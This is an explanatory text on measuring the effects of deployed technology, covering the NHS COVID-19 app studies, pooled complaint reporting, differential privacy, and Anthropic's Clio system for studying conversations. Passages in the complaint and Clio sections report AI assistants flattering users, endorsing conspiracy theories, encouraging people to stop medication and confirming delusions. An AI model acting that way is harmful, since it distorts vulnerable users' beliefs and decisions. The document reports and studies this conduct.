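Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues (2021), in *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App*, needed to know what share of the people the app notified went on to test positive. They couldn't follow anyone from notification to test, but they had daily totals of each and an estimate of the usual delay between them. They used the relationship

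expected positive tests today among recently notified users = share × Σ (notifications k days ago × probability that a positive test takes k days)

and found the share that best fitted the daily totals, which was 6.0%.

The app sent about 1.7 million notifications by the end of 2020, so about 100,000 of the people notified would have tested positive. To estimate how many cases the app prevented, Wymant and colleagues multiplied the number of infected contacts by the fraction of onward infections that quarantine could still prevent, by how well people quarantined, and by the number of later cases each infection would have led to. The figure for how well people quarantined was the weakest. In one set of surveys, only 11% of people said they had followed the rules properly, while more recent surveys put the share above 80%. The researchers' central assumption was that quarantine prevented 61%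 of the infections it could have.

They also compared areas where different proportions of people used the app. Users were more common in rural and wealthier areas, which might have had fewer cases anyway. The researchers found that later use of the app was associated with case numbers before its launch, so the areas must have differed in some way other than app use. This association disappeared when they compared only neighbouring areas with similar case numbers before the launch. In these comparisons, each additional percentage point of the population using the app was associated with 2.3% fewer cases, compared with 0.8% using the first method.

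Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, extended the first method to the app's whole first year. The table gives the estimates, with ranges in brackets.

| Study and method | Period | Cases prevented | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wymant and colleagues, model of notifications | To the end of December 2020 | 284,000 (108,000–450,000) | 4,200 (1,600–6,600) |
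| Wymant and colleagues, matched neighbouring areas | To the end of December 2020 | 594,000 (317,000–914,000) | 8,700 (4,700–13,500) |
| Kendall and colleagues, model of notifications | September 2020 to September 2021 | 1,000,000 (450,000–1,400,000) | 9,600 (4,600–13,000) |

The comparison of areas gives too high a figure if cautious communities both used the app more and took other precautions. The model gives too low a figure if users kept their distance to avoid a notification, because it counts only what people did after receiving one. Wymant and colleagues thought the truth probably lay between the two estimates. Several of them had worked on the app or advised the health department that ran it, but an unplanned experiment supports their conclusion that it worked. According to Kendall and colleagues, an update in October 2020 led to 2.9 times as many notifications per case, and the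 app's estimated effect became 2.4 to 2.8 times as large.

Kendall and colleagues couldn't repeat the comparison of areas for the full year, because people travelled more as restrictions eased, and infections and vaccinations had changed who was immune. Their estimate therefore depends entirely on the model. They assumed that people reduced their risky contacts after a notification by 60% before the Delta variant (plausible range 38% to 82%) and by 40% once it had arrived. They also assumed that every other policy would have been the same without the app.

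Much of the uncertainty is about what people did after a notification, and tracking every phone's location would be an intrusive way to find out. Reports from a few thousand volunteers about their contacts might have narrowed the range considerably, although such volunteers may also be unusually careful about quarantine.

### What totals can't show about individuals

The comparison of areas used cases in the whole population, including people without the app, who also benefit when an infected user stays at home. It can therefore capture effects on third parties that a comparison of users with non-users would miss, but it doesn't show whether users themselves were less likely to catch the virus.

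The ecological fallacy is the assumption that a pattern among groups also holds among the people in them. In 1950, the sociologist William S. Robinson showed that US states with more immigrants had higher literacy rates, even though immigrants were less likely to be literate. Immigrants tended to settle in states where literacy was already high.

The same thing could happen with rent. Suppose two towns each have 10,000 households, and some of them have chosen the new version:

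| | Northtown | Southtown |
|---|---|---|
| Households with the new version | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Missed payments in the town | 160 (1.6%) | 90 (0.9%) |
| Missed payments with the new version | 40 (2.0%) | 80 (1.0%) |
| Missed payments with the old version | 120 (1.5%) | 10 (0.5%) |

In both towns, households with the new version miss the rent more often. An analyst who saw only the first two rows might think the new version prevents missed payments, because Southtown uses it more and has fewer of them. But Southtown may have fewer missed payments because its housing is cheaper.

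Counting missed payments separately for each version solves this and gives the last two rows. These are still totals, but producing them requires linking each household's version to its rent record. Households also chose their own version, so the difference in missed payments may still have another cause. If the company randomises whole towns, as described earlier, it can compare town totals fairly without linking any household's records.

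### Sending the question to the data

When several organisations hold the records, they can count separately and combine the results. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) monitors drug safety this way through its Sentinel system. Health insurers and care providers keep their own patient records in a common format. When the FDA has a question, Sentinel's coordinating centre sends them all the same program. They run it on their own computers and return summary results, such as how many people started a drug and how many of those had a stroke.

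The budgeting company could ask banks to do the same. It would tell each bank which version its customers had, and the bank would return four totals: the number of households and the number of missed rent payments for each version. Adding the totals across banks gives the same answer as pooling the accounts, and the company never sees a transaction. But the banks learn which of their customers use the assistant, and those customers should have a say in that.

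Such a system can count only what the records contain. Bank records leave out rent paid in cash, and insurance claims leave out side effects that patients never reported to a doctor. Doctors also choose the drugs that patients in Sentinel take, rather than assigning them at random, so its analysts have to adjust for differences between patients and may miss some. A total can still reveal someone's information if a small bank has only two customers with the new version.

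### Waiting for people to complain

Complaints can reveal harms that nobody expected, whereas volunteer studies and totals measure outcomes that somebody has thought to ask about. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose a formal process in which people report bad experiences with a particular AI system and an organisation pools the reports to look for patterns that call for action.

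Dai and colleagues' main example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Users posted examples of the model encouraging people to stop taking their medication and endorsing conspiracy theories, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues argue that the posts worked partly by luck, because the problem affected many people and was easy to show in a funny or shocking way. Reddit accounts of users developing spiritual delusions over weeks of conversation did not bring a comparable response. That problem was also harder to fix, since OpenAI couldn't simply reverse an update.

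Third parties can also report problems that the user doesn't see. For example, someone might report that a chatbot has spent two weeks telling their partner that he is a "chosen one", even if he sees nothing wrong. Such reports can come from people who don't appear in any usage log, but they may reveal the user's private conversations without permission. Third parties also need to know that an AI system was involved. A landlord can see that the rent is late but not that a budgeting assistant advised the tenant to pay off a credit card first.

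Pooling complaints matters because a single one rarely shows a pattern. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank, which must respond. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from analysing those complaints together. By contrast, US health agencies search the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System for problems that are reported unusually often. Doctors noticed heart inflammation in individual patients after COVID-19 vaccination, and later analysis of the pooled reports helped show that the risk was concentrated in younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that breaking the reports down by age and sex from the start would have shown this sooner.

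Who runs the reporting system affects what the system can achieve. A company knows when it changed its product and can reverse the change, but it can also ignore the reports or keep them secret. An outside group can apply pressure through the press or the courts, but it may know little beyond the reports and may run out of funding.

### Missing reports and missing denominators

Patients and doctors don't report most side effects of medicines. In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of side-effect reporting systems and found that a median of 94% of cases went unreported.

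If 6% of households that missed the rent complained to the budgeting company, it would receive 300 complaints about the old version and 330 about the new one. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly a quarter of the time. A small difference in people's willingness to complain could also make the more harmful version look safer. If users of the new version blamed themselves more, and only 5% of those who missed the rent complained, the company would receive 275 complaints about it.

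Complaints work much better for a rare harm with an obvious cause. Suppose a fault makes the new version tell 200 households that their rent has gone through when it hasn't. If 6% complain, the company receives 12 reports of something that should never happen, and it can start looking for the fault. A panel of 5,000 volunteers would include only about one affected household.

Even an accurate count of complaints doesn't give a rate unless someone knows how many people used the system. An outside group that receives 330 complaints can't tell whether they come from 50,000 households or 500,000. Drug safety analysts partly avoid this problem by comparing the kinds of complaint that different drugs receive:

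reporting ratio = share of this drug's reports that mention the problem ÷ share of other drugs' reports that mention it

If 100 of 400 complaints about the new version mention missed rent, compared with 50 of 1,000 about other budgeting apps, the share is five times as high (25% versus 5%). This ratio is a reason to investigate, but not an estimate of risk. It would also rise if a news story prompted people to report missed rent, or if the company fixed a fault that had caused many other complaints.

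An agent can also assume a limit on how much reporting varies between groups. If families with irregular pay are at most twice as likely as other families to report a given harm, but submit five times as many reports per household, they suffer the harm at least two and a half times as often. Dai and colleagues describe a method for detecting unfair treatment that uses this kind of assumption. The calculation still requires the number of households in each group.

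The FDA faced both problems with dabigatran, a blood thinner that went on sale in the United States in 2010 for preventing strokes. The agency received many reports of serious bleeding, but doctors had known for decades that the older drug warfarin causes bleeding and had less reason to report it. The FDA used Sentinel's pilot system to count new users of each drug and how many of them bled, and found that bleeding rates were no higher with dabigatran. A later FDA study of Medicare patients, which adjusted for more differences between patients, found more bleeding in the gut with dabigatran but less in the brain.

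The budgeting company could likewise use complaints to decide what to measure. If a dozen families complained that the assistant had told them to pay a credit card before the rent, the company could randomise that advice and ask the banks to count missed payments.

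## What does differential privacy let an agent learn, and what does it hide?

A total can expose someone even when it covers many people. Suppose a bank reports that 41 customers using the new version of the budgeting assistant missed a rent payment. Anyone who already knows whether each of the other customers using it missed a payment can work out from the total whether one remaining family did. Differential privacy removes this certainty by adding random noise to a result before the bank releases it. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006, and the US Census Bureau used it to protect the 2020 census.

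### The definition

Let M be a method that takes a data set and produces a partly random result. M is ε-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set S of possible results,

probability that M(D) is in S ≤ e^ε × probability that M(D′) is in S

D and D′ can swap places, so the limit works in both directions. Whatever the company publishes, it would have been almost as likely to publish the same thing if any one household's data had been missing. The two probabilities can differ by a factor of at most 1.11 if ε (epsilon) is 0.1, 2.72 if it is 1, and 148 if it is 5, so a smaller ε means more privacy.

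*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, 2022) expresses the guarantee in terms of odds. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance (odds of 1 to 99) that a particular family missed the rent, and knows everything about every other household. A result with an ε of 1 can raise those odds to at most 2.72 to 99, a probability of about 2.7%.

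Differential privacy does not stop anyone from learning general facts. Kifer and colleagues give the example of a study that ended in 1972 and established that smoking causes lung cancer. An insurer can use that finding to charge more to a smoker born years later. The smoker may dislike the inference, but it can't be a breach of privacy in this sense, because the study contained no data about them. The average effect of the new version on missed rent is also a general fact, so differential privacy does not stop an agent from learning it.

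Many methods satisfy a looser definition, which adds a small number δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. Kifer and colleagues warn that people often misread δ as the probability that the original limit fails. In an extreme case, if δ is one in a million and the data cover a million households, a method could publish one random household's entire record and still satisfy the looser definition. Experts therefore often recommend a δ much smaller than one divided by the number of people.

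### Adding noise to a total

The Laplace mechanism is the standard way to publish a number with differential privacy:

1. Choose what to publish, such as the number of missed payments.
2. Find its sensitivity, Δ, which is the most that one person's data could change it.
3. Draw a random number x from the Laplace distribution, whose density is (1/2b) × e^(−|x|/b), with b = Δ/ε.
4. Add x to the true answer and publish the sum.

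Removing one household from the trial lowers a count of missed payments by at most 1, so Δ is 1. A shift of 1 in the true count changes the probability of any published number by a factor of at most e^(1/b), which is e^ε.

If ε is 1, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of about 1.4, and it exceeds 3 in either direction only 5% of the time. The company could treat the group sizes as public, since it chose them, and add noise to the 5,000 missed payments with the old version and the 5,500 with the new one. The noise in the difference then has a standard deviation of 2. Chance already causes far more variation in which households miss the rent:

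√(5,000 × 0.99 + 5,500 × 0.989) ≈ 102

The two sources together still give about 102, so the difference of 500 stands out as clearly as it did without the noise. Even an ε of 0.1 would raise the total only to 104. Some forms of the definition replace a person's record instead of removing it. If the replacement could also change which version the household had, both counts could change and the noise would double, but that would hardly matter either.

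In a trial this size, an agent that received only the two noisy counts could therefore learn the average effect about as accurately as one that read every bank record. But this is central differential privacy, which requires households to trust a collector with their true records.

### Adding noise on each phone

Under local differential privacy, each household adds noise before any data leave its phone, so the collector never has the true records. For a yes-or-no answer, the usual method is randomised response:

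1. The phone checks whether the household missed the rent.
2. It draws a random number to decide whether to tell the truth, which it does with probability p = e^ε/(1 + e^ε).
3. Otherwise it reports the opposite.
4. The company corrects the total for the expected number of false reports.

If ε is 1, p is about 73.1%. A household that missed the rent is then e times as likely to report a missed payment as one that paid, which is the largest ratio the definition allows.

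In the old group, about 3,655 of the 5,000 households that missed the rent would report a missed payment, and so would about 133,126 of the 495,000 that paid. The company would expect 136,781 reports of missed payments, 97% of them false. To estimate the true number, it subtracts the 134,471 reports it would expect if everyone had paid, then divides by 2p − 1, or about 0.462. The result is the correct 5,000 on average, but the division also magnifies the random variation.

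The estimated difference between the groups now has a standard deviation of about 965, compared with 102 before, so the company couldn't reliably distinguish the 500 additional missed payments from noise. About three times in ten, it would conclude that the new version prevents missed payments. To be as certain as with a trusted collector, it would need about 90 times as many households, or roughly 90 million. Even an ε of 3 would leave a standard deviation of about 256. Larger effects are easier to detect despite local noise. With an ε of 1, the million households would be enough to detect a rise from 1.0% to a little over 1.5% with 80% power.

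The gap between central and local privacy grows with the number of households. With ten times as many households, the central noise in an estimated rate falls by a factor of ten, but the local noise falls by a factor of only about three. Ohnishi and Awan (2023), in *Locally Private Causal Inference for Randomized Experiments*, proved that no local method can make the worst-case error shrink faster. For ε up to 1 and N participants, the worst-case mean squared error of any local estimate of an average effect is at least proportional to 1/(Nε²), unless it is already at its maximum.

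If the version each household used is also private, the way phones add noise can greatly affect the error. Ohnishi and Awan show that the mean squared error is proportional to 1/(Nε⁴) if each phone adds noise to its version and its outcome separately. They found that the phone can instead combine them into one number before adding noise. When a coin toss decides the version, that number is 2 for a missed payment with the new version, −2 for a missed payment with the old one, and 0 for a payment on time. The average of these numbers estimates the difference in rates. Halving ε then makes the mean squared error four times as large, instead of sixteen times.

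### Harm to one household

Suppose a monitoring system sees only differentially private results and has to decide whether the new version harmed a particular household. Balle, Barthe and colleagues (2019), in *Hypothesis Testing Interpretations and Rényi Differential Privacy*, explain the privacy guarantee to mean that no test of whether a given person contributed data can both avoid false alarms and reliably detect true cases. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) describes this limit as equivalent to the definition of differential privacy, so it applies to every test, however capable the system running it.

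*Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (2025) uses the definition to derive two limits on a test's power:

power ≤ e^ε × false-alarm rate

1 − false-alarm rate ≤ e^ε × (1 − power)

With an ε of 1, a test that raises false alarms 5% of the time can detect at most 2.72 × 5% = 13.6% of true cases. Raising alarms at random 5% of the time would already detect 5% of them. Detecting 80% at the same false alarm rate would require an ε of at least 2.8, the natural logarithm of 0.80/0.05.

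The limit loosens quickly for groups. Removing k households one at a time changes the probability of a result by a factor of at most e^ε at each step, so by at most e^(kε) in total. Replacing ε with kε in both inequalities gives the limits in the middle column of the table, for an ε of 1 and a 5% false-alarm rate. The last column shows how well a count with Laplace noise performs when the true count would otherwise be zero.

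| Households harmed | Highest possible power of any test | Power of a noisy count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| 2 | 36.9% | 36.9% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 75.1% |
| 5 | 99.4% | 96.6% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

One such count is the number of households affected by the fault described earlier, which falsely reports that the rent has gone through. If the fault affects 200 households, the noisy count will be within 5 of 200 more than 99% of the time, and the company will know it has a problem. If it affects only one household, an exact count would reveal it, but the noisy count probably won't.

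For ordinary missed payments, the privacy noise hides much less that would otherwise be detectable. The old version's count already varies by about 70 through chance, so nobody could notice ten extra missed payments even in the exact total. The company therefore loses the most information to differential privacy when a harm is very rare and has an obvious cause.

A trusted collector can still look for the one household in its own records, because the guarantee covers only what it releases. If each household adds noise to its data before sending it, the collector can't do this. If preventing the harm requires finding that household, someone has to use data that the guarantee doesn't cover.

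### Looking for unusual cases

Researchers who study outliers, the records that differ most from the rest, face the same problem. *Differentially Private Analysis of Outliers* (Okada, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2015) calls outlier detection and privacy protection "intrinsically conflicting tasks", because detection aims to pick out unusual individuals and privacy protection aims to hide whether any given individual is in the data. The paper proposes publishing the number of outliers and the combinations of characteristics in which they are most common, instead of identifying them.

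Even counting outliers is harder than counting missed payments, because one household can affect whether others are outliers. Suppose a household is an outlier if fewer than five others have monthly spending within $100 of its own. Five households spend $2,000, five spend $2,200 and one spends $2,100, so there are no outliers. If the $2,100 household starts spending $9,000, it becomes an outlier and the other ten are each left with only four households within $100, so the number of outliers jumps from 0 to 11. The Laplace mechanism would need enough noise to cover a jump of 11, and Okada and colleagues found that the upper limit on such jumps grows exponentially with the number of characteristics. They reduce the noise by basing it on how much one household could change the count in the actual data, with an adjustment to keep the amount of noise from revealing too much about those data.

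Other researchers have relaxed the guarantee. *PCOR* (2021) presents a method for releasing the contexts in which a particular record is unusual. The method could give the full guarantee only if those contexts stayed the same whenever any one other record changed, but experiments showed that they often change. It therefore guarantees privacy only between data sets in which those contexts are the same.

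A more common approach is to protect only normal records. *DPOAD* (Mohammady, Wang and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which relatively strong privacy made one in three detected anomalies a false positive. Protecting only normal records avoids this, but the data owner must know which records are normal before adding the noise, which is impossible if the owner has hired an outside analyst to find the anomalies. In *DPOAD*'s method, the owner first sends the analyst samples with ordinary noise. The analyst uses them to estimate how the data are distributed, and the owner then adjusts the noise to hide the records that are probably normal. Compared with two standard methods, this improved detection accuracy on real data by up to 100% for parking records and by 100% to 500% for credit card customers.

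*Achieving differential privacy for k-nearest neighbors based outlier detection by data partitioning* (2021) lists several other relaxations, most of which assume that what counts as an outlier does not depend on the rest of the data. It also describes an approach by Edward Lui and Rafael Pass that instead gives outliers more protection than everyone else. The disagreement is partly about who the outliers are. Someone looking for card fraud or malware wants to expose them. But a household that misses its rent because of bad advice has done nothing wrong, and it may have more to lose from exposure than its neighbours. A family with seasonal work might also look abnormal and lose its protection even though nothing has happened to it.

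### Publishing results every week

A company that monitors a product will want to publish results repeatedly, and each release weakens the guarantee. Kifer and colleagues explain that the total ε is at most the sum of the ε values of the individual releases. Suppose the company publishes the number of households that missed a payment in the past four weeks, with fresh noise and an ε of 1 each week. After two weeks, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate could detect harm to one household with a probability of up to 36.9%, and after three weeks up to 95.3%. After a year, the total ε has reached 52 and the guarantee is useless. If the true count stayed the same all year, anyone could average the 52 results and round to get the exact number. Averaging would reduce the standard deviation of the noise from 1.4 to 0.2.

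The sum is a worst case, and the actual loss is often smaller. For example, if a phone uses randomised response twice and gives two different answers, the answers cancel out and reveal nothing. A company that promises privacy still has to plan for the worst case.

To keep the total ε at 1 for the year, the company could give each weekly release an ε of 1/52. The privacy noise in the difference between the versions would then have a standard deviation of 104, and combined with the 102 from chance, the total would be about 146. With monthly releases, the privacy noise would fall to 24 and the total to about 105. Weekly releases would add little useful information, since rent is due once a month.

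Noise from the normal distribution, known as Gaussian noise, can be better for frequent releases, as Stewardson, White and Groce (2026), in *Differentially Private Average Treatment Effect Estimation by Propensity Score Blocking*, point out. Lebeda, Even and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agnostic Differentially Private Causal Inference*, measure the privacy of such noise with a number ζ. Telling whether a result came from D or D′ must be at least as hard as telling apart two bell curves whose centres are ζ standard deviations apart. The values for separate releases combine as

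total ζ = √(ζ₁² + ζ₂² + …)

which grows more slowly than a sum. With Gaussian noise, the company could hold the same test to a power of 13.6% after a year of weekly results, and the noise in each week's difference would have a standard deviation of only about 19 instead of 104. In exchange, it would give less protection against more cautious tests. One that allowed false alarms only 0.1% of the time could detect a true case up to 0.55% of the time, twice as often as with an ε of 1.

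Older methods such as leaving out small counts don't allow this kind of accounting. Kifer and colleagues compare the problem to solving equations, where one equation in three unknowns leaves their values open but three equations together can determine them exactly. Lebeda and colleagues point out that a single estimated effect is unlikely to expose anyone, but researchers usually publish other statistics with it, and many studies reuse the same data. They cite an attack that reconstructed a large share of individual records from published US census totals.

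Once the company has published a noisy count, however, anyone can analyse it as often as they like without weakening the privacy guarantee.

### Why small minorities lose most

The Laplace mechanism adds the same amount of noise to a count of 10 as to a count of 5,000. The table shows how this affects groups of different sizes when 1% of households miss the rent. The last three columns are standard deviations.

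| Households with one version | Expected missed payments | Chance variation | Privacy noise, ε = 1 | Privacy noise, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 5,000 | 70 | 1.4 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 1.4 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 14 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 14 |

Privacy noise becomes as large as chance variation when the expected count falls to about 2/ε². That count is 2 missed payments if ε is 1, and 200 if ε is 0.1. An ε of 0.1 would hardly affect the overall result but would more than double the uncertainty about a minority with 1,000 households on each version.

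Dividing households into separate groups does not use up more privacy. If each household belongs to only one town, for instance, the company can publish a count for every town with an ε of 1, and the total ε is still 1. But if it also publishes counts by age and by pay pattern, each household appears in three sets of results, so their ε values add up. The company could combine small groups to reduce the noise, but that might hide the minority that the new version harms.

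### Estimating effects without a trial

When households choose their own version, the company needs personal details to compare similar households. Each step of the calculation can reveal some of those details, so it uses up part of the privacy budget, the total ε the company will allow.

Stewardson and colleagues' main method first estimates each person's probability of receiving the treatment from their characteristics. It then groups people with similar probabilities, adds noise to the number of people and the total outcome for each treatment in each group, and averages the differences. The three steps use 10%, 35% and 55% of the privacy budget. Stewardson and colleagues also adapted an existing method that used half the data to estimate the probabilities and the other half to estimate the effect. Their version uses all the data for both steps, with a smaller ε for each, which requires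 about the same privacy noise and leaves less error from small samples.

In simulations with a true effect of 2, the original version of that method had a typical error of 2.5 with 500 people and an ε of 0.25. Stewardson and colleagues' main method had a typical error of 0.58 under the same conditions, and below 0.1 with more than 1,000 people and an ε of 1.

They also used earnings data from participants in a US employment programme and from comparison groups of different sizes. Nobody knows the true effect, so the table shows the typical difference between the private estimate and one made without privacy noise. In each case, it gives the result from the more accurate of their two methods.

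| | 2,675 people | 438 people | 313 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated effect without privacy noise | $2,240 | $4,610 | $3,870 |
| Typical error, ε = 0.25 | $8,490 | $15,580 | $23,530 |
| Typical error, ε = 1 | $1,750 | $4,230 | $5,520 |
| Typical error, ε = 3 | $600 | $1,980 | $2,120 |

With a few hundred people, only an ε of 3 gave errors clearly smaller than the effect. At that level, a test of whether one person's data was included, with a 5% false-alarm rate, could be correct up to 95% of the time.

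Protecting less of each record can improve accuracy. *PrivATE* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates an effect by matching each person with similar people who had the other treatment, and limits how many times any one person can be used as a match. Raising the limit improves the matches but gives each person more influence, which requires more noise. With only the outcome protected and an ε of 0.5, the relative error was below 0.2 on several data sets. Protecting only the outcome might suit a study of test scores in which everything else is already public, but it would leave a household's income and choice of version unprotected.

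An estimate also needs an accurate margin of error. Schröder, Hartenstein and Feuerriegel (2025), in *PRIVATE*, showed that the usual calculation can fail badly when it ignores the privacy noise. In simulations with an ε of 0.5, intervals that should have contained the true effect 95% of the time did so only 1% to 4% of the time. Their method adds noise to both the estimate and its variance, then widens the interval to account for the noise in the estimate. Its intervals contained the true effect 95% to 96% of the time.

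A valid interval can still be too wide to be useful. Schröder and colleagues applied their method to 5,735 intensive care patients to estimate how a heart catheter affected the probability of death. With an ε of 0.1, the 95% interval ran from −1.87 to 2.37. A difference between two probabilities must lie between −1 and 1, so the interval excluded no possible effect. With an ε of 0.5, it ran from −0.39 to 0.48, which still left open whether the catheter raised or lowered the probability of death.

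Lebeda and colleagues reduce the noise by dividing the data into many parts and training a separate prediction model on each. They average the models' predictions, so one person's data can affect only one model, and add noise only to the final results. They tried the method on about 3,200 patients from Alzheimer's studies. Privacy widened the intervals, but patients who took a common type of dementia drug still had significantly worse test scores after a year. This isn't good evidence that the drug does harm, because doctors had not assigned it at random and treated and untreated patients had little in common. The analysis used ζ = 1, which allows a test for whether one person's data was included to detect it up to 26% of the time with a 5% false-alarm rate.

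### When effects differ between people

Estimating how an effect varies between people takes more data than estimating its average, and privacy noise increases the extra amount needed. *Differentially Private Estimation of Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (Niu, Nori and colleagues, 2022) uses records from a real experiment on phone calls that encouraged people to vote. The calls had almost no effect, so the researchers altered the records to add an effect that depended on a person's age and whether they had voted in 2000. They then compared methods that estimated a different effect for each type of person with a method that gave everyone the same average.

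With an ε of 16, which offers almost no privacy, the flexible methods were more accurate once they had about 3,000 people. With an ε of 1, they needed about 20,000. Reducing ε from 16 to 1 multiplied their mean squared error by about 1,000 in a sample of 500 people, but by less than 10 in a sample of 32,000. Most of the added error was random, so larger samples can reduce it. Research on this problem is less advanced than research on averages, and Lebeda and colleagues leave the problem for future work.

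The company can avoid much of the difficulty if it knows in advance which difference matters. In the earlier example, the new version raised missed payments from 3% to 4.5% among households with irregular pay. With 100,000 such households on each version, that is 3,000 missed payments on the old version and 4,500 on the new one, and noise added centrally with an ε of 1 would have a standard deviation of only 2. If the company already knows which households have irregular pay, it could detect this harm even with noise added on every phone. The estimated difference would then have a standard deviation of about 437, so an increase of 1,500 would be clear, although the increase of 500 across all households was not.

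## How do AI companies study effects without reading every conversation?

A company can easily count missed rent payments and add noise to the count before publishing it. But many of the budgeting assistant's effects begin with something it tells a family, and a conversation can't be reduced to a single number. The same conversation may also mention a diagnosis, an employer or a divorce. Anthropic and several of its competitors now have AI models read such conversations and show researchers only what many of the conversations have in common.

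### From conversations to clusters

Anthropic built the best-documented of these systems to study how people use its Claude models. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, introduced it under that name, and the company now calls it Anthropic Insights. It processes a sample of conversations in five steps:

1. A small model reads each conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what task the user wants done. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other private information.
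2. Another model turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm then groups similar answers into clusters.
3. The system discards any cluster that contains too few conversations or too few different accounts.
4. A larger model looks at a sample of the answers in each cluster and writes a title and a short description, again with instructions to omit private information.
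5. A model grades each description for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5, and the system removes those that fail.

For example, when a user in a public data set asked for a caption for a video about small-business marketing, Clio summarised the request in a sentence and put it in a cluster about writing social media captions. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations would cost about $49, so a company can study far more conversations than its staff could read.

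An analyst sees each cluster's title, description, size and breakdown by other features such as language, but not the conversations themselves. A model still reads every conversation in the sample, and the company still stores them. Clio limits what people at the company learn about a user without reducing what the company collects, so it doesn't address objections to the collection itself.

To check Clio's accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct topic out of 20, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, its accuracy was 84%.

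They also graded 5,000 real conversations for private information, which they defined broadly enough to include details that point to a small business or a village of 100 people. About 10% of the conversations contained such information, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries from the first step and none of the cluster descriptions. The grader was an AI model that had correctly classified 98% of test examples. However, the researchers had made the unsafe examples by adding fictional private details to safe descriptions, and real leaks may be less obvious.

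Anthropic turns off some of these protections when it looks for misuse. The system then keeps small clusters, skips the privacy check and can link its results to accounts, although only a few authorised employees may see those results. In one case, the system found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them.

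With the protections on, the system can miss rare harms. In the fault described earlier, for example, 200 of the million households were falsely told that their rent had gone through. If the company sampled one conversation from each of 100,000 households, it would expect to include about 20 of those 200. Even if those 20 formed their own cluster, a minimum cluster size of 50 would remove it.

### Signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

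*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Clio to look for a harm it calls situational disempowerment. People are disempowered in this sense to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values.

The paper's example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince them that the forest is degraded scrubland, which distorts their beliefs. It might pressure them into putting economic needs above the environment, which distorts their judgement. Or they might correctly understand the forest's importance but submit a public comment, written by the assistant, that misrepresents their position.

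A transcript seldom reveals what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first removed less relevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the potential in the rest from "none" to "severe". When it rated the potential moderate or severe, it also looked for signs that the harm had happened.

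| What the model looked for | Example | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements | A user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Severe potential to distort actions | A user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.1% |
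| Severe vulnerability | A user is in an acute crisis | About 1 in 300 |
| Signs of distorted beliefs | A user acts on a conspiracy theory that Claude endorsed | 0.048% |
| Signs of distorted actions | A user regrets sending a message that Claude wrote | 0.018% |

Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment was more common among vulnerable users, although vulnerability itself is not a harm caused by Claude. The researchers detected no cases in which a user's value judgements had clearly become distorted.

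Even at these low rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs and 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user. Rates also varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

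These figures depend on how well the models rated conversations. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, and a moderate case rated severe would count as within one level. The first model also wrongly removed more than a tenth of the conversations that had a moderate or severe rating on some measure.

When Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, it was most often by agreeing with something the user already thought. The belief was most often about what another person was thinking or feeling. For example, Claude might call a user's partner a narcissist after hearing only the user's side. The partner may lose the relationship because of the conversation, and nothing in the transcript will show it.

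Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of positive ratings than average. People who rate conversations may not be typical, but this is still evidence that approval is a poor proxy for well-being. Training a model to maximise approval could therefore make the problem worse. In the same data, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether this was because the models, the users or the kinds of people giving feedback had changed.

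Privacy rules kept Sharma and colleagues from following a person from one conversation to the next, so they could detect harm only if its signs appeared in the same conversation as the advice. Someone who sends a message Claude wrote and regrets it a week later may never tell Claude. Sharma and colleagues therefore think their rates of actual disempowerment are probably underestimates.

However, the study had no comparison group, so those rates could overstate Claude's impact. Some users who acted on a conspiracy theory might have done so without Claude's encouragement.

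### Letting outsiders choose the questions

In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies using the system: a Stanford laboratory that studies language technology, an Oxford laboratory that studies how people process information, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Stanford and Oxford studied conversations from Claude.ai, and METR studied conversations from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic (2026) reported early results in August.

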